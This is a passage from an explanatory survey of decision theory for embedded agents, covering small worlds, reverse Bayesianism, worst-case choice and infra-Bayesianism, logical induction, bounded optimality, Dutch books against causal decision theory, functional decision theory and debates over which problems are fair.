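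Lewandowski and colleagues tested this with neural networks that observed only their own actions. They estimated interactivity by measuring how much continued learning reduced prediction errors. Linear networks maintained their interactivity scores, and adding layers raised the scores considerably, but the scores of networks with standard nonlinear units collapsed. The networks had at most four layers, and the researchers suspect their training method partly caused the collapse.

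The need to keep learning comes partly from choosing interactivity as the goal, since a predictor that stops changing has zero interactivity by definition. An agent that wanted money instead might do well to learn a trade and then stop learning. The construction shows precisely why an embedded agent's model must be incomplete, but not how the agent should choose with such a model.

### Savage's small worlds

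Savage discussed this difficulty in 1954. Taken literally, his theory has a person choose once, among plans for her whole life, after considering every possible state of the world. He associated this with the proverb "look before you leap", and admitted that nobody could plan even a picnic that way. People instead make decisions as they arise, and confine each one to what he called a small world, a simplified table in which every state and outcome groups together many finer possibilities.

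The umbrella table is a small world, and it can lead to the wrong choice because it leaves out wind. The table gives a utility of 5 to carrying the umbrella in the rain. Suppose the walker got this 5 by averaging 8 in calm weather and 2 in wind, which she assumed were equally likely. If nine rainy days in ten are windy, the utility should be 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.6. Taking the umbrella is then worth 0.6 × 2.6 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.56, less than the 4 from leaving it at home. The small world leads to good choices only if its averages are right, and to check them the walker has to think about the larger world she was trying to ignore. Savage thought the danger of being misled was remote, but he could not find a usable test for it.

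### Discovering a new outcome

A small world can include wind implicitly, but the walker may meet something she had never thought of. Bayes' rule cannot help her then, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities already in her model.

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, developed a theory for this situation. They construct the states from the acts and consequences the agent knows about, and each state specifies the consequence of every act. Two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are 3² = 9 states. If it discovers a third act instead, each of the original four states splits in two, giving 2³ = 8.

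When the agent discovers a new consequence, the ratio between the probabilities of any two old states *s* and *s′* stays the same:

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(s)}{P_{\text{new}}(s')}=\frac{P_{\text{old}}(s)}{P_{\text{old}}(s')}$$

When she discovers a new act, the same holds for the groups of new states into which the old ones split. Karni and Vierø derive this rule from axioms about preference. The most important is that a discovery does not change the agent's preferences between acts that differ only in the old states.

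Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, have an example to which we can add numbers. Someone is deciding whether to see tonight's film without knowing what is on. She thinks it is a thriller with probability 0.6 and a comedy with probability 0.4. A thriller is worth 10 to her, a comedy 0 and staying at home 5. Then she realises that it might be a drama, which would be worth 4:

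| | Before | If she gives drama 0.25 | If she gives drama 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Comedy | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Drama | – | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Value of going | 6 | 5.5 | 4.8 |

The ratio of thriller to comedy is 3 to 2 in every column, as the rule requires. But whether she should go depends on the probability of a drama, which the rule does not determine. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory does not determine the agent's initial probabilities either. That is true, but a Bayesian has to set them only once, while this agent needs a new probability after every discovery. Karni and Vierø (2016) later extended the theory to agents who expect to discover consequences they cannot yet describe. Such an agent assigns a probability to making a discovery and a utility to whatever it turns out to be.

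Steele and Stefánsson object that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Suppose the filmgoer instead realises that the film's language, which is foreign to her, could be easy or hard. She knows that the cinema's owner has simple tastes, so she gives "easy" a probability of 0.8. She associates easy language with thrillers, so she gives a thriller a probability of 0.8 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is hard. Her probability for a thriller is now 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7, which changes the ratio from 3:2 to 7:3. She does not seem to have made a mistake. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) makes a similar point about agents who take the mere existence of a new idea as information about the world.

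A defender could divide the agent's reasoning into two steps, a discovery that preserves the ratio and then an ordinary change of belief. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the second step would be hard to justify, since she has learned nothing further that could prompt it. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also proposes two stages, but in his the agent first revises her list of possibilities and then extends her beliefs to the new list. He argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second. Schipper (2025) lets an agent who is not fully confident in her probabilities replace them when she becomes aware of something new.

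Keeping the ratios is a sensible default when a discovery is irrelevant to the old possibilities, but the agent has to judge for herself whether it is.

### Choosing by the worst case

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for agents who cannot settle on a single probability distribution. The agent considers a whole set 𝒫 of distributions and values each act by its lowest expected utility among them:

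$$V(a)=\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Aryal and colleagues give an example with two levers, each of which pays 1 or nothing. The first pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities may change every round for unknown reasons. The agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 for the first lever and 0.4 for the second, and pulls the second. A Bayesian needs a probability distribution over the possibilities before she can choose. If she spreads her probability evenly, she also pulls the second lever, but with some other distributions she pulls the first.

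This can help an agent with an incomplete model, because a set of distributions can specify one fact correctly and leave the rest open. The agent can be sure of an average of at least 0.4 without knowing how the second lever works, even if an opponent controls the machine. The set must still contain the truth, but this is much easier to ensure than including the truth in a list of exact hypotheses.

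The rule can make an agent abandon her plan when she learns something. Take an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in unknown proportions, like one that the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous. Bet A pays 1 if a ball drawn at random is red or yellow, and bet B pays 1 if it is black or yellow. B wins with probability exactly ⅔. A might win with a probability of only ⅓, since there may be no yellow balls, so the agent plans to choose B. Someone then draws a ball and tells her that it is not yellow. If she updates each distribution separately, A still wins with probability at least ⅓, but B may now have no chance of winning, since there may be no black balls. She switches to A, although she could have foreseen this news and planned for it.

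Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, avoids this reversal. After an observation, the agent records, for each distribution, what her plan would have earned in the cases the observation ruled out. If the urn has few black balls, it has many yellow ones, so what B would have earned on yellow makes up for its poor prospects now. With these records included, B is still worth ⅔ and A at worst ⅓, so she keeps to her plan. As in updateless decision theory, her choice still depends on what would have happened in cases she knows did not occur.

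Aryal and colleagues built a small working version for problems without changing states. When they gave it only one distribution, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent. In another experiment, one lever paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents did not know which was which. In a "risky" world, the better lever also had a small chance of costing 1,000. The worst-case agent used ordinary probabilities for which lever was better, but none for whether the world was risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always took the act with the highest expected value. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy for someone who knew the true world:

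| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Worst-case | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Critics say worst-case choice is too cautious, and the last two rows support them. When nearly all worlds were safe, the worst-case agent had about a hundred times the Bayesian's median regret, because it avoided a good lever over a trap that was almost never there. In the example with unknown probabilities, the agent would keep pulling the second lever even if the first paid more for years. That makes sense if someone may be manipulating the machine, but is wasteful otherwise. Worst-case choice also gives no guidance when the agent's set includes an equally bad catastrophe for every act, because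 all acts then tie.

The obvious remedy is to use a smaller set and keep ordinary probabilities for whatever the agent can estimate, as Aryal and colleagues did for the levers. But the agent then has to choose the set as carefully as a Bayesian chooses a prior. The case for the rule is strongest when a mistake would be irreversible and the agent has no good estimate of how likely it is. The third row shows how much harm a bad estimate can do, although that Bayesian made an extreme error in being almost certain of the wrong kind of world.

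### The best program for a given machine

Finding the act with the best worst case can take even more calculation than finding the one with the best average. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's theory of bounded optimality (1995) takes the cost of calculation into account by evaluating programs instead of acts. Let *M* be a machine, 𝓛 the set of programs that can run on it, and V(ℓ, M) the expected utility of running program ℓ on *M* in the agent's environment. The boundedly optimal program is

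$$\ell^*=\arg\max_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}}V(\ell,M)$$

If the walker's bus leaves in five minutes, a program that finds the ideal answer about the umbrella in an hour scores worse than one that finds a decent answer in a minute. The best program is the one that does better overall than any other program that fits on the machine, and it may well choose acts that are not the best available.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, point out that this moves the decision from the agent to its designer. Finding the best program is generally hard, and a designer in the same world may run into the same paradoxes of self-reference as the agent. Demski and Garrabrant object similarly to a related proposal, in which an imaginary superintelligent designer picks an agent to place in the world, because an embedded agent cannot step outside the universe to decide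 how it should think. If it tried to find its own best program, it would usually face a harder problem than the one it started with.

### Uncertainty about what follows

An agent with limited computing power may be unsure of something even when it has all the relevant facts. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, imagine a computer whose program you know. You might be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss you did not see. Or you might know the input but not the output, because the program checks whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and you have not worked it out. They call this second kind of uncertainty logical uncertainty. You can resolve it by thinking alone, whereas the first kind requires looking at the coin.

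Standard probability theory can't represent uncertainty about logical truths, because it gives them all probability 1. Demski and Garrabrant report that if an agent instead starts with imperfect probabilities and conditions on each theorem as she proves it, her beliefs may oscillate wildly. This is another case where every hypothesis is false, because no computable distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a rich enough theory.

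Logical induction relaxes the requirement that nobody could profit from the agent's beliefs. The agent's probability for each sentence serves as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. If the agent prices "the program outputs 0" at 70 cents and "the program outputs 1" at 60 cents, a trader can sell it one share of each for $1.30 and will pay out at most $1, since both cannot be true. To rule out every such trade, the agent would have to know every logical fact. A logical inductor only has to ensure that no trader who uses a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits over time while risking a limited amount.

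Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, report that a computable algorithm can meet this standard, and that several kinds of good reasoning follow from it:

- If a fast program can generate a list of theorems, the inductor learns to give each one a probability close to 1, often long before it could find a proof. Otherwise a trader could keep buying the underpriced shares.
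- If nobody can quickly predict the digits of π, it learns to give about 10% to "the *n*th digit is a 7" for large *n*.
- Consider a series of sentences, each stating that the inductor's probability for that very sentence on a certain day is below 50%. A high probability would make the sentence false and a low one would make it true. The inductor's probabilities for these sentences converge to 50%.

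Logical induction's guarantees concern the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory provides no useful estimate of how much computation a given task needs. Logical induction is also not a theory of choice. If an agent never takes a $10 bill because it greatly underestimates what it would gain by doing so, logical induction does not by itself correct that estimate.

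### Learning which promises to trust

Oesterheld and colleagues apply the idea of a market directly to choices. Their agent faces an endless series of decision problems. Each round, it picks an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not define what reward the other options would have given. A hypothesis is a method that recommends an option in each round and promises a specific reward for following it. The agent considers a set of hypotheses that take little enough computation to run. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions.

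First, it does not overestimate its own rewards on average in the long run. If its estimate in round *t* is *e*ₜ and its reward is *r*ₜ, then

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)\le 0$$

The other condition applies to any hypothesis that, in infinitely many rounds, promises more than the agent's own estimate. The agent must keep testing this hypothesis by following its recommendation, and may keep rejecting it only if the total reward from these tests falls short of the total promised by an amount that grows without limit.

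Together, these conditions solve the repeated five-and-ten problem. Let the bills be worth 0.5 and 1, and suppose the agent always takes the 5 and estimates 0.5. The hypothesis "take the 10 and expect 1" predicts a higher reward than the agent's estimate in every round, so the agent has to test it. Every test yields exactly 1, as predicted, so the agent cannot keep rejecting the hypothesis and must raise its estimate to 1. Because it may not overestimate on average, it must then take the 10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The agent never needs to know what the 10 would have yielded in the rounds when it took the 5.

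The same reasoning yields general guarantees. If there is always an option that provably gives at least a certain reward, and the agent can easily identify it, the agent's average reward will be at least that amount in the long run. The agent also learns to value an unpredictable option at its average reward. Suppose one option gives a reward equal to a distant binary digit of π, 0 or 1, and the other gives 0.6 for certain. According to standard theory, the agent should calculate the digit, but a bounded agent that cannot predict such digits learns to take the 0.6.

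The theory also covers a problem in which standard theory contradicts itself. One option pays ½. The other pays 1 if the agent's program would choose the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all logical facts and always chose the better option could not exist here, because whichever option it was going to choose, the other would be better. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to take the ½, since the other option has paid 0 every time it took it. By the same theorem, it learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem if doing so reliably pays. Taking one box does not reliably pay when the predictor knows only the agent's habits, so the theorem does not guarantee that the agent learns to do so in that case.

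Oesterheld and colleagues prove that one can build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to the limit of its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. Small regular allowances let failed hypotheses bid again. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that the agent always needs more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, though only slightly more. None of these hypotheses has to describe the world correctly, so the theory does not assume realizability.

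When two such agents play a game repeatedly, they can settle on almost any outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed act. In the prisoner's dilemma, this includes mutual cooperation, even though each agent cares only about the current round. The agents can reach it if each tests defection only in rounds when the other is testing it too. Defecting then yields 1 in every test, so a hypothesis that predicts more than 2 from defecting overestimates each time, and its errors add up. Other pairs of agents that meet the conditions end up very close to mutual defection, so the theory does not predict which outcome a pair will reach.

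An agent that does without counterfactuals must keep testing options for itself forever. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a high reward for the lever with the trap, the agent has to keep pulling that lever from time to time, however bad the results. This is tolerable only because no reward can be lower than 0 and each choice determines the reward for only its own round. The guarantees also apply only in the long run, so an agent can choose badly for a million rounds and still meet both conditions.

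## How to judge a theory of rational choice

Causal decision theory ranks acts, updateless decision theory ranks policies, and bounded optimality ranks programs for a given machine. To decide which is right, we need to know what a theory should assess and by what standard. Both questions are harder to answer for an embedded agent, because its world can respond to its act, the policy behind the act, or the hardware that carries out the policy.

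### Acts, policies and whole agents

Imagine that robots face Newcomb's problem, and that someone assesses their options purely by effects. The answer depends on what that person gets to choose:

| Object of choice | What the predictor looks at | Best option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An act, after the prediction | anything | take both boxes | $1,000 more than taking one |
| A policy, before the prediction | the robot's code | take one box | $1,000,000 |
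| A whole robot, before the prediction | the colour of its casing | a red robot that takes both boxes | $1,001,000 |

In the last row, red robots have nearly always taken one box, so the predictor puts out the million for any red robot. The builder therefore does best with a red robot that takes both boxes.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill recommends assessing things such as acts and character by the same causal standard. He thinks defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even if it is better to be a person who cooperates, for instance because other people can tell what sort of person you are.

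Causal and evidential theorists may disagree partly because one side assesses acts and the other policies, but they still disagree when both assess the same thing. Causal theorists already accept that one should sign a contract to take one box if the predictor has yet to act, and one of the sequential versions of EDT conditions on the agent's whole policy. Neal's predictor, however, uses facts such as birthplace, which a new policy would not change. The policy of taking both boxes therefore has better effects, just as the act does, yet EDT still favors taking one. Similarly, a policy of not smoking protects Susan from the lesion no more than a single refusal does.

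The diagnosis fits the dispute over functional decision theory (FDT) better. MacAskill complains that FDT's defenders sometimes assess acts, sometimes the people who follow a theory, and sometimes average results. He argues that if they are asking which procedure is best to run, FDT is not a rival to CDT and EDT, which assess acts directly. He adds that none of the three would be the best procedure for a human, because their calculations would take far too long.

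### Choosing an agent from outside the world

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) developed a formal theory of the best whole agent. They embed the agent in two steps. First, they let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code and memory, while a separate device still runs the code. Then they remove the device, so that the agent is part of the environment's bits and the environment does its computing too.

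A designer picks the initial bits π₁, up to a maximum length ℓ. Write πₜ for what they have become by step *t*, ρ for the designer's model of how the world changes, and *u* for the value of a history. The weights γₜ determine how much each step counts. The best agent is

$$\pi_1^*=\arg\max_{|\pi_1|\le\ell}\;\sum_{t\ge 2}\gamma_t\,\mathbb{E}_\rho\big[u(\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_t)\mid\pi_1\big]$$

The formula contains no actions or observations. The designer chooses once, and the laws of the world determine what happens after that. The formula also needs no time limit for the agent's calculations, because the world determines how much computing the agent gets.

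One of Orseau and Ring's examples uses the Game of Life. If ℓ is 10,000, the designer fills a square of 100 by 100 cells. The utility is 1 at every step as long as a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may arrive from outside and destroy it. The best square might contain something that learns to detect and avoid gliders. But the Game of Life also has simple patterns that absorb gliders, and the formula would select a ring of these if it protected the heart better.

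Demski and Garrabrant object that embedded agents cannot step outside the world to choose like this. Their objection applies to the designer too. Orseau and Ring say that only the programmers who write the initial program genuinely choose, but also point out that these programmers are part of the environment. A complete ρ would then predict what the programmers write, leaving nobody to make the choice.

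The formula could still be a standard that nobody applies directly. MacAskill compares this to chess, where checkmate determines who has won but is a poor guide to the opening moves. Wyeth and Hutter worry instead that the theory assumes too little to be a useful account of intelligence, which seems the more serious objection. In Newcomb's problem, the formula can select a one-boxing robot or a red two-boxing one, depending entirely on ρ, and Orseau and Ring admit that they know very little about the ρ of our universe.

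### Axioms on preference

A more traditional standard is whether a theory follows from plausible axioms about preference, as Savage's does. Schwarz asks for such a derivation of FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can adapt Joyce's derivation of CDT, but Schwarz doubts it. Joyce's proof requires that when an agent supposes an act, its probabilities remain coherent and give that act probability 1. Supposing a mathematical falsehood seems to violate the first condition. Blackmail cases violate the second, because if FDT recommends refusing to pay, the threat probably never arrives and the agent has nothing to refuse.

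Deriving a theory from axioms does not show that it is right, since CDT has Joyce's representation theorem and EDT can use Bolker's. Axioms strong enough to decide between theories tend to assume the disputed point.

Updateless choice violates one such axiom, that an agent certain of each act's outcome should choose the best act. MacAskill calls this axiom Guaranteed Payoffs and argues that FDT violates it in the following case. You must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box is free but contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases left a note saying that she put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right box. FDT recommends taking the left box.

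In a comment on the critique, Demski replies that we should judge a policy by its expected value before the prediction. The policy of taking the left box kills you only if the predictor errs, while the policy of taking the right box always costs $100. The left-box policy is better unless you would pay more than $10²⁶ to avoid that death. Demski adds that anyone who poses a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and judge the agents by how well they do across that whole process. This is the same dispute as the one over updateless choice, and an axiom cannot resolve it because each side rejects the other's axiom.

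### Immunity to sure loss

A Dutch book is a series of deals that an agent will accept one by one but that together guarantee it a loss. Philosophers often use Dutch books to argue for expected utility theory. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) constructs one against causal decision theory.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, so whichever box he buys contains the money with probability 0.25. Buying a box loses him $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25), so if he follows EDT, he buys neither.

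Under CDT he uses his probabilities from before the choice. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his probabilities that she predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and box 2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These sum to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one is ½ or more. Buying that box has an expected gain of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys a box.

To make the loss certain, the seller predicts the buyer's choice on Sunday, schedules the sale for Tuesday, and offers on Monday to cancel it for $0.20. The buyer knows on Monday that he would buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average. Under CDT, he should pay the $0.20, although he could refuse both offers and lose nothing.

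A causal theorist could reply that a rational buyer is too hard to predict. But the seller only needs to be right 55% of the time if she uses $2.10 instead of $3. The buyer then expects to gain at least 5 cents from one of the boxes, but loses 5.5 cents on average. Most people are probably that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over 2.2 million rounds. A buyer could defeat this seller by tossing a coin to choose a box, but not a seller who sees the toss and empties the boxes.

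In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz objects to the version of CDT in the argument. He thinks a choice should maximise expected utility by the agent's beliefs at the time of choosing. The buyer then cannot rationally settle on either box, because settling on one makes the other look better. He cannot settle on buying nothing either, since both boxes would then probably be full, so he should stay undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how his indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay on Monday. If she can foresee it, no choice is stable. Schwarz finds it intuitive that buying nothing is still better than buying a box, which is the advice the buyer needs, but his theory does not clearly imply this.

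Oesterheld and Conitzer consider other ways to repair CDT. One is for the buyer to follow on Tuesday whatever policy he would have committed to on Monday. He would then decline to pay the $0.20, because refusing both offers is a better policy, but he would still buy a box and lose money on average. Another is for him to value each box by its worst case, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. He would then buy nothing, since either box might be empty, and he could still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

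A case by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, which Schwarz also discusses, is harder for CDT. You take one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle (A for B, B for C, C for A). A reliable predictor has predicted both choices. She put nothing in the box she expected you to end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a debt of $100 in the one before it. Suppose you hold A. If you expect to keep it, A is worth $0 and B is worth $100. If you expect to swap, A is worth −$100 and B is worth $0. Either way, swapping looks $40 better after the fee, so it is a stable choice under CDT. But if the predictor is right, you end up with an empty box and have lost $60. An evidential agent keeps its first box and loses nothing.

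Schwarz replies that the set-up favors evidential agents, because the predictor puts a debt in a causal agent's first box and nothing in an evidential agent's. Causal theorists give the same reply to the argument that one-boxers end up richer. We must decide whether this reply succeeds before we can say whether the loss shows a fault in CDT, and we cannot use a Dutch book to decide that. The practical worry is more convincing. As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, few people have a reason to set up Newcomb's problem, but anyone who can predict a causal agent can profit from selling it boxes.

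### Whether an agent would keep the rule

We can also ask whether an agent that follows a rule would choose to keep following it. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent would pay before the prediction to become a one-boxer. An evidential agent would do the same if both boxes were transparent and it had not yet looked. Yudkowsky and Soares say they know of no problem they consider fair in which FDT gives an agent a reason to abandon it.

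In one blackmail case, a program will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless she pays $1,000. The blackmailer runs the program only on people she expects to pay. She correctly identifies everyone who would pay, but she also wrongly expects payment from 9 in 10,000 of those who would refuse. Payers lose $1,000 each, and refusers lose $900 on average. Under functional decision theory, a victim should refuse even after the threat arrives. A victim who follows the theory doesn't want to switch to causal decision theory at that point, because she still compares the two policies by their average losses.

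But this means that FDT passes the test by its own standard. A rule that only ever recommended itself would pass too. Failing is not always a fault either. If someone offered $1,000,000 to anyone who permanently gave up a certain rule, that rule, if sensible, would usually recommend accepting. A causal theorist can say the same about Newcomb's problem.

### Success over many problems

The blackmail case also shows that whether refusing beats paying depends on how success is measured. Refusers do $100 better than payers across everyone, but $999,000 worse among people who have received the threat. *On Functional Decision Theory* suggests that the first comparison suits an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. Even then, the best rule depends on the world and on what the agent cares about. If twins in the prisoner's dilemma value each other's payoffs as much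 as their own, cooperating is worth 4 to each if the other cooperates and 3 if the other defects, while defecting is worth 3 or 2. CDT then recommends cooperation, and Schwarz would rather build a CDT agent with these values than one that follows FDT.

One could hope for a rule that does best in every problem, so that it wins by any measure. Orseau and Ring point out that this is impossible if environments can read the agent's code. The proof is short:

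1. Take any policy π.
2. Let E be an environment that reads the agent's policy. It pays 0 in every round if the policy is π, and 1 in every round otherwise.
3. In E, π earns nothing and every other policy earns the maximum.
4. So π is not the best policy in E. Since π could be any policy, no policy is best in every environment.

Learning does not help, because π already includes everything the agent would do in response to what it learns, and E penalises all of it. In an ordinary environment where mistakes are reversible, by contrast, an agent can eventually discover which acts are rewarded.

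Some policy may still have the best average. Shane Legg's measure of intelligence, on which Orseau and Ring build, averages an agent's results over all computable environments, weighted as in the Solomonoff prior. AIXI scores highest on this measure, more or less by definition. But any average requires someone to choose the weights. Suppose we pair E with an environment that gives a reward of 1 to π and 0 to every other policy. If the two environments are equally likely, every policy averages ½ across them, so the pair doesn't affect the ranking. If E is more likely, π averages less than the other policies across the pair.

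### Which problems are fair

Yudkowsky and Soares would rather exclude problems like E. Informally, they call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition, because the predictor rewards people who predictably take one box, whatever their reasons. It would be unfair if the predictor scanned people's brains and penalised causal theorists for being causal theorists. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival.

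Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, shows how hard it is to make this precise. The paper describes a problem that can be constructed for any decision theory X. An agent may take one of two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box is empty if X permits taking it and holds $2,000 otherwise.

- If X permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, and anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000.
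- If X permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing, and anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000.
- If X permits either, the opaque box is empty, so someone who always takes the transparent box does at least as well as any follower of X and better than some.

Whoever fills the boxes needs to work out what X recommends, but does not need to know anything about the person choosing. Everyone finds the same contents, so the same act gives everyone the same result. Causal theorists therefore cannot object, as they do in Newcomb's problem, that the winners had better options.

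Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar game, which punishes anyone who acts as a certain follower of FDT would. They think we should compare that follower's result with a causal agent's result in the matching game, which punishes anyone who acts as a causal agent would. But they do not know how to find the matching game for every problem, or whether it always exists.

Skalse considers the reply that followers of different theories do not face the same problem. Their physical situations and observations are the same, but if they know which theory they follow, they may assign different probabilities to the contents of the opaque box given each choice. We could require that both agents have the same beliefs for a comparison to be fair, but this would often rule out comparisons in Newcomb's problem too, because a causal and an evidential theorist who can predict their own choices will have different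 beliefs about the opaque box. Using this reply to protect a theory from Skalse's problem therefore weakens the results-based case for one-boxing.

One could also reply that X is right to recommend the transparent box, because its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. But someone who follows another theory, takes the opaque box and gets $2,000 does not seem to be making a mistake. The right act would then depend on which theory a person already follows, which Skalse finds hard to make sense of.

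The definition of fairness also depends on what it means for an outcome to "depend" on behavior. Schwarz points out that EDT often does better than FDT if this means evidential dependence. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the result also depends on what is already in the box. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defends the idea of fair problems by appealing to symmetry, and argues that critics would not hold any other decision method to such a strict standard. Someone could punish the followers of any theory, so the mere possibility of punishing FDT is no argument against it. But symmetry justifies ignoring such problems only if they are about equally likely for each theory, as with E and its pair. An engineer would be foolish to ignore such problems in a world where people punished only followers of FDT.

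### One theory or many

In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi set out a general theory of rational behavior with three branches. Decision theory covers a person's rational pursuit of their own utility, ethics covers the rational pursuit of society's common interests, and game theory covers rational individuals who each pursue their own interests. Newcomb's predictor does not fit easily into any of them. Unlike the weather, it responds to the agent, but it need not have interests of its own or pursue them rationally.

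The alternative is to treat rationality as relative to a class of problems. CDT might be right where only acts have effects, and a theory of policies might be right where others can read the agent's policy. Orseau and Ring's designer would be needed only where hardware matters too. This fits the proof that no policy is best everywhere, but the agent still has to identify its problem's class. A rule for identifying the class, combined with the theories it selects from, is itself a general theory, and one can construct Skalse's problem for it too.

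The two views are closer than they seem. "Follow the policy with the highest expected utility over the problems you may face" is a general rule, but which policy it selects depends on which problems the agent considers likely. It also leaves open whether to calculate expected utility causally or evidentially. Harsanyi's ambition can therefore be met by a general rule, but not by a single policy that every agent should follow in every world. Even the general rule is only an ideal for an embedded agent, because such an agent cannot list all the problems it may face.
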